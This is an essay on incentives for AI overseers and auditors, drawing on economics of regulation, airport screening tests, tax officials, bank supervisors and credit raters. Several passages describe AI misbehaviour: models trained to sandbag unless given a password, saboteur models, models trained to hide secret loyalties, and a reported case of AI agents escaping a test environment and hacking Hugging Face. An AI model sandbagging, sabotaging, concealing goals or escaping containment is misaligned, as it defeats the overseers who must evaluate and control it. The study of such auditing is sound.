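When p is 1%, someone who approves everything unread is still right 99% of the time. The paper proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI improves. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and checkers care only about their average income, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Other formulas may slow this growth but can't stop it, and neither can random spot checks or comparisons with other people's answers. Back-checks of the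 kind used in Gujarat have the same problem, because once violations are rare, an auditor that calls every developer safe will almost always agree with the back-check.

The remedy is sentinel auditing. With probability ρ, the system deliberately shows the checker a wrong answer, and the checker receives a bonus b for correcting it. In the paper's simplest example, the checker's effort is

e = ρ × b

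where e is also the chance of catching an error. With sentinels in 10% of tasks and a bonus of 6, checkers catch 60% of errors, however rare the AI's own mistakes are. In the same example, a reward for every correct answer would have to be 6 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 600 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme, together with a method for choosing which answers to check, on a political survey and a set of protein data. Together they cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein data. But the checkers were simulated and responded to money as the theory assumes, so the savings are weak evidence about real people. The scheme still did better than the alternatives in a further simulation where the checkers made only 25–75% of the predicted effort.

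The impossibility result carries over to regulators fairly well, with the share of unsafe developers in place of the AI's error rate, but regulators are tested on far fewer cases. A checker may see thousands of answers, whereas a government that plants faults in 20% of an overseer's five audits a year runs one test a year. A high-quality overseer with a detection rate of 0.6 fails that test 40% of the time. Planting several faults in the same audit would help, because an overseer with an independent chance of finding each fault would miss all of three only 6% of the time.

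### Covert tests at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has long planted threats to test its airport screeners. Software adds fictional guns and bombs to X-ray images of real bags, and screeners who spot too few have to retrain, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Undercover testers also carried prohibited items through checkpoints about 6,500 times a year.

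In 2015, ABC News reported that a separate undercover team from the Department of Homeland Security had got past the screeners in 67 of 70 tests. In another round in 2017, screeners failed around 80% of the tests, according to Fortune (2017). This is only slight evidence of improvement, because the tests may have differed in difficulty. GAO found that the TSA's own tests had probably made screeners look better than they were.

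GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) helps explain why. It compared tests run by an airport's own TSA staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff. At checkpoints, screeners consistently caught more when local staff ran the test. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said they often knew about tests because the testers always used the same bag. Even a very good contract would fail if screeners could tell this easily that they were being tested.

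Rahman cites airport tests as a real example of Bob's contract, but they lack its payments, since a screener who fails is sent for training. Cutting the screener's pay might also be unfair, because the screener may not be solely to blame. A representative at a US Congress hearing quoted the department's inspector general, who had blamed failures in September 2015 on technology and procedures as well as human error. An AI auditor that misses a planted fault could likewise blame the developer for restricting its access. Finding a weakness through testing also doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. By September 2018, none of the nine weaknesses that TSA testers had submitted to a new repair process since 2015 had been formally resolved.

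### Blind exercises on AI models

Researchers have begun to test AI auditors in a similar way. One team trains a flaw into some models, and another team has to find it without knowing which models have it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran such an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. Of five models, two deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities unless the question contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 hours of work, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two flawed ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, compared with an average of two and a half for coin flips.

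Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had better results at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company, but not to hide it, and added two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The largest exercise is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per attempt, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

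These success rates mostly reflect how well the trainers hid the flaws. A government that wants to compare two overseers should therefore test both on flaws from the same pool.

The test also needs to include clean models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor looked for hidden quirks in an unmodified model. It concluded that there was no quirk only 8% of the time under one set of instructions to the model, and about half the time under two others. An auditor like that might find most planted faults and still be useless. Rahman's contract guards against this by also paying for a correct all-clear. With faults in 20% of audits, a search cost of 1 and a detection rate of 0.6, the payments would have to exceed about 8.3 for a find and 2.1 for a correct all-clear to make searching earn more than flagging everything or nothing. If an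 overseer reports a fault where the government planted none, the government has to check whether it is real before refusing to pay.

### Are planted faults like real ones?

Results from Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the way a fault is planted strongly affects how easy it is to find. The best tool exposed up to 87% of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. It helped little when models had learned the same behaviours from examples and then had the stronger training in secrecy. Taylor and colleagues point out that a flaw trained in directly may be harder to find than one that arises by accident, because the model need not reason about it in writing. They also think that real underperformance could be harder to overcome than the password kind. So it isn't clear whether planted tests overstate or understate an overseer's ability to deal with real faults.

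This is a bigger problem for measuring overseers than for motivating them. Yin and colleagues argue that an artificial error can be somewhat easy to correct and still motivate overseers, as long as finding it takes the same careful checking. But suppose an overseer finds 90% of planted faults and 30% of real ones. The government would think it had an excellent overseer, while developers who knew the true rate would not be deterred, since deterrence in the earlier example required a detection rate of about 43%.

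Overseers may also learn to recognise planted faults and search hard only when they suspect one. In the sentinel model, this weakens the incentive gradually. If checkers' estimate of the chance that an ordinary task is a sentinel is 80% of the true rate, their effort falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and it reaches zero only if they can identify sentinels perfectly. A government could reuse genuine mistakes, as Yin and colleagues recommend, for example by giving the overseer an older version of a model with a flaw that the developer fixed but never disclosed. The AuditBench models would be a poor choice, because anyone can download them and practise on them.

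### Who plants the fault

The government needs a developer's help, or at least its permission, to train a flaw into the developer's model. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers don't always have access to model training. If the developer's engineers do the work, they know what the flaw is and can tell the overseer. The developer loses nothing by doing so, and the overseer could then collect the reward without having to search for the flaw.

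*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise AI systems at leading companies. The proposal is modelled on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. It is meant to test the companies' defences, but a fault left by such a team could also test the overseer, and few people at the developer would have to know about it.

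Testers can also plant a flaw without changing the model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test in which the researchers added the flaw to the tool an AI auditor used to question a medical model. They hid this part of the tool from the auditor and logged every query to check whether the auditor had tried to look inside. A government that ran the interface between overseers and models could do the same, though only for faults that show up in a model's answers.

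Faults could also be planted in a developer's safety records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a researcher carried out AI safety projects both honestly and with deliberate sabotage, and auditors had to judge each record without knowing which kind it was. A test like this wouldn't require changing any model, but the developer would still have to hand over false records on request. A law would probably have to require that, because a developer with a lenient overseer has no reason to help expose the leniency.

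## Salaried officials in public agencies

A government that plants faults, repeats measurements or withdraws payments relies on officials to do it, and most officials receive the same salary whatever they find. Anything that makes them diligent therefore has to come from elsewhere: fear of losing the job, hope of promotion, the agency's budget, public blame or a later job in industry. The modelled comparison of private auditors with a government regulator was based on the assumption that the regulator stayed diligent.

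### The value of keeping the job

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, gave the classic account of how a salary can keep an official honest. An official who is caught looking away loses the job, so honesty pays if

chance of being found out × value of keeping the job > gain from looking away

The value of keeping a job is how much more it pays than the official's next best job, summed over the years remaining. For an inspector who earns $150,000, could earn $110,000 elsewhere and has ten years left, that is $400,000. If the chance of being found out is 5%, any favour worth more than $20,000 is tempting. Raising the chance to 25% raises that threshold to $100,000, but even certain discovery would not deter an inspector offered $500,000.

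The extra pay can come late in the career. In the two-period version of the model, suppose an inspector can gain $10,000 from misconduct in each period, with a 20% chance of being caught. To deter misconduct in the last period, pay has to exceed the outside wage by $50,000. Ignoring interest, the first period then needs no premium, because an inspector caught early loses the later $50,000. A generous pension works the same way.

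AI agencies would struggle to meet this condition, which requires the public job to be better than the alternative, because a skilled evaluator of AI models can often earn much more at an AI company. An evaluator with that option loses nothing by being dismissed unless the reason for the dismissal deters other employers, and AI companies may not be deterred by a record of leniency toward AI companies. Becker and Stigler also proposed giving enforcers a share of the compensation that offenders pay, but this brings back the problems of paying enforcers for the violations they catch.

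### Careers and missions

Governments seldom pay officials by results, and Tirole (1993) explains why in *The Internal Organization of Government*. An agency has several goals, some of which nobody can measure, and a bonus for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Often no second agency exists to compare it with. Tirole therefore expects career prospects to provide much of the motivation that bonuses provide in companies.

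In the simplest model, which Tirole takes from the economist Bengt Holmström, an official's performance is

performance = ability + effort

Future employers see an official's performance and pay for the ability they infer from it, so the official works hard to look able. Employers expect this and allow for the usual effort when they judge ability. The extra work therefore doesn't mislead them, but an official who slacked would look less able than they are. Officials therefore work until the cost of a little more effort equals the weight they put on the future.

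Tirole then changes the plus sign to a multiplication sign:

performance = ability × effort

Now there are two equilibria. In one, employers consider performance on the task and officials work at it. In the other, officials make no effort, so employers can't learn about their ability from the results and ignore them, which gives officials no reason to work. Officials who don't know their own ability prefer the second equilibrium, because their expected future pay is the same and they avoid the work.

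An AI agency could settle into either equilibrium for each of its tasks. If future employers judge its staff by published reports, the staff will write reports, and a weak record of finding hidden dangers won't count against them. Tirole suggests that a clear mission, set by law or by a forceful leader, can help select the better equilibrium. But an agency with a strong mission tends to neglect its other duties, so it matters a good deal whether the mission is to find dangers or, for example, to help domestic companies grow.

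### Buying an official's silence

Capture may need no change in the rules, only an official who keeps quiet. In the account that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole developed, the regulator may come across evidence that the government lacks. If the regulator reports it, the government can regulate the firm more tightly and the firm loses money. The firm is therefore willing to pay for silence, in cash or, more plausibly, with a future job. To prevent this, the government has to ensure that

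reward for reporting > value to the official of what the firm would pay for silence

Suppose a finding would delay a new AI model and cost its developer $100 million. The developer could spend up to that amount on secret favours to persuade an official to suppress it. Such favours are inefficient, so suppose each dollar spent is worth only ten cents to the official. A reward for reporting the finding would still have to exceed $10 million to outweigh the favours. A government is unlikely to pay a civil servant that much for one report.

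The alternative is to give the official fewer decisions that are worth influencing. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, conclude that governments should respond to the threat of capture by reducing the interest groups' stakes in regulation. Fixed rules do this. If every powerful model must wait 60 days before release, whatever an official thinks of it, nobody gains by influencing the official about the wait. The drawback is that harmless models wait too, and a good official can't use what they know to change the wait.

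### Paying tax officials by results

*Tax Farming Redux* reports a two-year experiment in which Khan, Khwaja and Olken tested a reward of this kind on property-tax officials in Punjab, Pakistan. The province has 482 tax districts, each staffed by an inspector, a clerk and a constable. The economists randomly assigned 218 districts to one of three bonus schemes and used the rest as a control group.

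The first of three pay schemes for tax collectors gave each team 20–40% of the revenue it collected above a benchmark based on past years. The second also raised or lowered pay according to taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments, which surveyors checked independently. In the third, senior officials ranked the teams using wider criteria, including their own judgement. Many staff at least doubled their salaries.

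Revenue was about 10% higher than in the control group. The simplest scheme raised revenue from current-year taxes by about 16%, the second raised it by about 8%, and the third had no clear effect. Taxpayers were no less satisfied on average, and assessments were no less accurate.

Bribes also rose. Taxpayers in the bonus districts reported a going rate for bribes about 32% higher than taxpayers in the control group did, and said people paid bribes more often. Most properties kept their old assessments. The additional revenue came mainly from a small number of valuable properties that officials newly assessed or reassessed, apparently at their true value. The owners of these properties paid much more tax but did not report higher bribes.

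This split is what the paper's model predicts. For each rupee of tax evaded, let r be the official's bonus for collecting it, α the taxpayer's cost of evading and β the official's cost of helping (risk, or a bad conscience). They collude as long as

r + α + β < 1

Suppose that 100 rupees are due, β is 0.2 and the two sides bargain equally well. Without a bonus, a taxpayer with α = 0.3 pays a bribe of 45. With a 30% bonus, the sum of α, β and the bonus rate is 0.8. This is below 1, so the collusion survives, and the bribe rises to 60 because the taxpayer must compensate the official for the lost bonus. For a taxpayer with α = 0.6, the bonus raises the sum from 0.8 to 1.1, so that taxpayer stops bribing and pays the full 100.

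If an official is rewarded for penalizing a developer, the developer must offer a larger bribe to prevent it, but a reward that is too small won't stop the collusion. For AI, the necessary reward could be very large. An official might get a share of the developer's fine, but the developer would pay to avoid both the fine and any delay to its product. If the delay costs more than the fine, even a reward equal to the entire fine may not be enough.

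The results are also more about disclosing information than finding it. Khan and colleagues think the officials already knew much of what the properties owed and had been using that knowledge to extract bribes. A bonus can quickly get officials to reveal what they already know, but an official overseeing AI developers often has to find the danger first. A correctly taxed property also brings in revenue every year, whereas once a developer starts to behave safely, the official has nothing more to catch.

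### Capture without a bribe

An official can also serve a firm by accepting its help. In the model in *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010), a regulator can pay to produce an accurate report or pass on a less accurate one that the firm supplies for free. The government sees only that it has received a report. Passing on the firm's report saves the regulator the cost of producing one, and the firm makes more profit because the report is less accurate. Both benefit without making a secret deal that could be exposed.

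Agrell and Gautier give the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, which relied on industry consultants when it wrote rules for the chemical vinyl chloride. The consultants estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion, but it cost less than $280 million. The agency was poorly placed to do its own research, because its staff fell from about 2,300 to 2,100 between 1971 and 2004 while the number of workers it covered doubled. Agrell and Gautier describe it as a continual target for cuts because people saw it as hostile to industry. An agency that regulates strictly may therefore lose the funding it needs to keep doing so.

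Relying on developers' own evaluations seems a more likely danger for AI agencies than bribery. Developers have the models, the computing power and most of the experts, and will often be glad to supply a finished evaluation. An agency needs enough staff of its own to repeat some of that work, or it can't know how much accuracy it is giving up.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

It is usually hard to tell whether one regulator is more lenient than another or just oversees better firms. The two explanations can be separated in American banking, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, using the same rules and rating scale. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks in *Inconsistent Regulators*.

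Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. Their strictness also led banks to report more bad loans and hold more capital when it was the federal supervisors' turn to examine them. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before the federal examiners arrived, so the true difference may be larger. Lending did not grow more slowly during the federal turns.

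More banks failed where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones. When the state supervisor's leniency relative to the federal one was one standard deviation above average, a bank was 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove that leniency caused the trouble.

The strongest explanation for the states' leniency was concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its supervisors and the federal ones grew by about half. Lack of skill also mattered. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard, but the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. The paper found no sign that supervisors' hopes of a banking job caused the leniency.

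Before a reform in 1994, both of a bank's supervisors generally examined it every year. When they began to alternate, ratings became more generous than those of similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Alternating saves everybody work, but two AI agencies that took turns would probably be more lenient than two that examined the same developer together.

### Does the prospect of an industry job weaken enforcement?

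Some officials later work for the firms they regulate, a pattern known as the revolving door. According to one theory, officials go easy on future employers. According to the opposing "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, they enforce the rules vigorously to show their skill, because firms want to hire people who understand the rules.

The most direct evidence that officials favour prospective employers comes from the US patent office, where applications reach examiners more or less at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners who left for private firms had granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted more patents to other firms in the same postcode as those employers, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that went to a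 future employer later received 21–27% fewer citations, which suggests they were worse.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied officials still in their jobs. US federal employees whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their former agency on an employer's behalf for a year after leaving. In 33 agencies, suspiciously many salaries were just below the threshold. The economists estimate that 49% of staff in the affected agencies respond to this incentive by staying below the threshold, giving up about $6,400 on average. After the restriction was extended to the SEC, lawyers above the threshold, whose prospects in industry had worsened, became more active in enforcement.

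Evidence from banking, by contrast, is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators trade leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more regulators left for other jobs in periods of intense enforcement, when firms presumably valued their knowledge most. Tabakovic and Wollmann also cite a study in which law firms defending clients against the SEC hired its harsher lawyers. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that financial firms' shares rose by 0.6% on average when the firms announced the hiring of a former regulator, but investors could have been pleased about either expertise or favours.

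These findings may be consistent. A patent examiner makes a decision about one named firm, which can see who made it. A bank examiner or lawyer who is tough on the whole industry demonstrates skill to potential employers without necessarily offending any one of them. AI evaluators resemble both. Finding a dangerous capability in a model is an excellent way to demonstrate skill to AI companies, which hire people who can do it. But there are few such companies, and each will know who recommended blocking its product. The prospect of a job may therefore encourage officials to detect dangerous capabilities but discourage them from disclosing or acting on what they find.

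Longer bans on industry jobs would not necessarily help. In the model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, a two-year restriction reduces leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, partly because officials can avoid the restriction by keeping their pay below the threshold that triggers it. An AI agency that already struggles to match private salaries could lose a larger share of recruits.

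### The AI agencies in late 2026

The main national and European bodies that test or supervise advanced AI are parts of larger public organisations. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce. All three depend on public budgets, so they don't need developers' fees, but they need the goodwill of politicians who may also want AI companies to invest. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced models, puts its office in the Department of Financial Services, which charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them.

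Public agencies cannot easily match the pay at AI companies. The nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI was worth more than 11 years of basic pay at the 2021 US pay threshold. Agencies can still attract people who care about the work or want a few years of experience there, but the second group is drawn partly by the prospect of a later job in industry.

The rules on jobs after leaving an agency are fairly mild. The American one-year restriction covers only contact with the former agency, so a senior evaluator could join an AI company and immediately advise it behind the scenes. This restriction does not apply to less senior staff, though others apply to everyone. EU officials must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid those that conflict with its interests. Britain can require senior officials to get approval for new jobs for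 up to two years after they leave.

No one at these bodies would automatically lose pay over a missed danger. A miss could bring an inquiry, a new director or a budget cut that would make further misses more likely. For example, Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in 2008, and a congressional investigation largely blamed slow action by its regulators. Congress later abolished the bank's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, but moved its staff to other regulators, so most of its examiners kept the jobs that Becker and Stigler would have threatened to take away.

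### State attorneys general and the suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, are in a different position because most are elected, they run on state budgets, and they can use general consumer law without waiting for an AI statute. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, which they had the power to obstruct, and demanded better protection for children using ChatGPT. "We leave it to them for the how," California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025).

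On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and that the attack was one of at least 80 incidents. The state wants a court to order safer testing, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the disputed practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed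 reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

The case shows how late this kind of oversight comes. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21, and Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the attorney general has the problem in Laffont and Tirole's model, but without a regulator between the state and the firm. The firm holds the evidence, and nobody from the state was there to see it.

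An attorney general's rewards also resemble an adversarial incentive. A successful suit brings publicity, which helps in the next election, while few voters would blame the office for a danger it had no duty to look for. Such an incentive usually collapses after it succeeds in deterring violations, but this is less of a worry here because the office has plenty of other work. However, between scandals, the office has little reason to keep an expensive team for testing AI models.

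California also has a strong financial interest in the companies. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence of independence. But the bank supervisors were most lenient when their local economy was weak, so a slump in the AI industry would be a harder test. Action by other states helps, because a company would find it difficult to win over all of them. Several other attorneys general are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, and eight states sued the company in October over harm to ChatGPT users.

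### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Federal officials would gain much more power under the legislation that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

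That charge usually means that established companies want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It deserves an answer, since Anthropic would help to shape rules that its competitors must also follow, and a large company could more easily afford to comply. But a company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad for the public. Outside testing and resident evaluators would counter soft capture by giving the government information that it now has to take from developers.

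The risk of capture might be greater after the law passed. If officials could block training, their opinions would be worth a lot of money to developers, and evaluators who worked in a laboratory every day would get to know their most likely future employers well. The fixed waiting period is less vulnerable to capture, provided officials cannot shorten it or decide which models count as "much stronger".

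## Auditors paid by the firms they check

Amodei's plan calls for outside testing, so someone has to hire the testers. In most industries, the firm under inspection chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Duflo and colleagues cite financial accounts, food safety and carbon offsets as examples. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

The usual defence of this arrangement is that auditors depend on their reputations, so one that reports too favourably on its clients will soon lose its business. The strength of this protection depends on how many clients the auditor has and how often overly favourable reports are exposed.

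### When reputation keeps an auditor honest

Suppose that bad news always costs the auditor the client, and that exposure as a flatterer always destroys its whole business. Honesty then pays if

chance of exposure > client's share of the auditor's income

With 100 equal clients, a 1% chance of exposure is enough to keep the auditor honest. With five clients it takes a 20% chance, and an auditor with a single client never gains by reporting bad news. If exposure destroys only half the auditor's business, the thresholds double to 2% and 40%.

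AI auditors have few potential clients, which weakens their financial incentive to be honest. If a hidden danger has a 5% chance of surfacing and being traced back to the audit, the auditor needs more than 20 clients paying equal fees before honesty is in its financial interest. There may not be 20 companies building the most advanced models.

A large audit firm can also fail when its employees depend on one client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By the formula, Andersen should have been strict. But the partners who handled Enron's account made the decisions, and they depended on Enron far more than the firm did. The scandal destroyed Andersen. Brundage and colleagues present the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron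 doesn't quite fit that description.

The economists Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro developed this argument more fully for credit rating agencies in 2012. These agencies grade how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the bond's issuer usually pays for the grade. In the model, an agency inflates a rating when the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. This is most likely in a boom, when few bonds fail and the agency is unlikely to be caught. It is also more likely when many investors trust ratings without question, because an inflated rating helps an issuer only if investors believe it.

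Competition can make matters worse in this model, because issuers can shop around and buy only the best rating. Shopping does harm even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each honest auditor independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly clearing an unsafe AI system. A developer that hires three auditors and publishes only the most favourable report then has a 27% chance of getting an all-clear, and one that hires five has a 41% chance.

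If an issuer pays a rating agency before the rating is known, the agency isn't rewarded for a favourable rating on that deal. New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to this in 2008. Issuers can still shop around for the best rating, so Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro would also have agencies publish every rating they produce. Even then, an agency has a reason to rate a bond generously if it wants to be hired for the issuer's next one.

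### Who pays for a rating

Credit rating agencies have been paid both by investors and by the issuers they rate, so economists can compare the two systems. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, then began charging issuers, as its rival Moody's already did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) looked at bonds that both agencies had rated. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The increase was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where Standard & Poor's had the strongest incentive to inflate its ratings.

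Two studies from around the time of the 2008 crisis reach similar conclusions. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors, that rated the same companies. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This pattern is better evidence that payment affects ratings than the gap alone, because two agencies could disagree for many innocent reasons, but those reasons shouldn't be related to the fees.

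The other study, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams within one agency. One rated complex bundles of debt and dealt with the business side, and the other monitored the same products later. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted which products the agency would later downgrade. So the agency had the knowledge to do better, and, as in Gujarat, the incentives were more at fault than the people.

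### A board that inspects the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress still let companies choose and pay their own auditors, but it created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to supervise the auditors. The PCAOB sets audit standards, inspects audits and can fine auditors or bar them from the business. Three former chairmen of the SEC also argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this.

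The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). The board's most serious type of finding is that a firm signed off on a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence. The auditor is at fault in such cases even if the accounts are accurate.

Vigilant pay stops encouraging careful oversight once all developers are safe, because careless overseers then have no unsafe developers to miss. Inspecting the audits themselves solves this problem. Suppose a board inspects a quarter of all audits and fines each deficient one 5. With Bova et al.'s flat payment of 1.2 and cost of quality of 1, a low-quality overseer then expects to lose 0.05 per developer and a high-quality one earns 0.2, however the developers behave.

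This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise deficient work. Accounting inspectors can compare it with detailed standards, but AI evaluators don't agree on what a sufficient test is. Inspection also rewards work that looks thorough on paper. Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits still tend to focus on procedure and so can miss larger problems.

The research on whether inspection improved audits is fairly encouraging. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. However, the countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways that affected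 these results.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) followed audit firms over time. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later criticised the controls of more clients, including clients whose accounts were wrong. It also charged higher fees, which suggests it was doing more work.

### The board in 2026

The PCAOB's latest inspection results look very good. In the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 26% of the audits it examined at the four largest firms had serious deficiencies. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each firm, so the latest drop is far too large to be due to chance.

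CLS Blue Sky Blog doubts that the audits improved that much. If the earlier trend had continued, the figure would have been 14% or 17%. The board also published no study of what the firms did, although it had published one the year before. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. Firms may challenge findings before publication, so the board could have removed some at their request. The blog concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

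In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate took that part out. The SEC then removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026). It also cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, used to work at Ernst & Young. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported that he told an advisory group in April that inspectors should use the audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients. Relying on those assessments might let the board inspect more audits, but it also resembles the soft capture that Agrell and Gautier describe.

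A low deficiency rate could mean that the auditors did good work or that the inspections were lax, and the same ambiguity arises when an AI auditor finds nothing. Anyone who copies the PCAOB for AI, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, would therefore also need a way to test the board, perhaps by planting deficient audits among those it inspects.

### How AI evaluators get their money and access

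Most of today's AI evaluators rely on donations or on payments from AI companies. METR says it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. However, it does accept large amounts of free computing from developers to run its tests.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks whoever commissions its work to pay the market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars Apollo from making the fee depend on the result or taking other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation with outside investors, and that a separate team would build products for monitoring AI agents. It reserved board seats for directors who can prioritise the mission, and gave the first seat to Daniel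 Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who risked his equity.

Those safeguards are better than most, but Apollo's planned customers for its monitoring products include companies that build the most advanced agents, some of which it also evaluates. American law restricts what else accounting firms may sell to the companies they audit, because a lucrative side contract gives the auditor more to lose. The published parts of Apollo's policy don't address product sales.

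Illinois's law of July 6, 2026, is the first in the US to require AI developers to hire and pay an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It applies from 2028 to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the bill as McDermott described it before its signing, in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

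A ban on fees that depend on the audit's results is useful, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The law also gives the state no explicit right to see the unredacted report, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, so officials may struggle to judge the audit's quality. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer kept to its own published safety standards, so a developer could pass by promising little.

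### Six days at OpenAI

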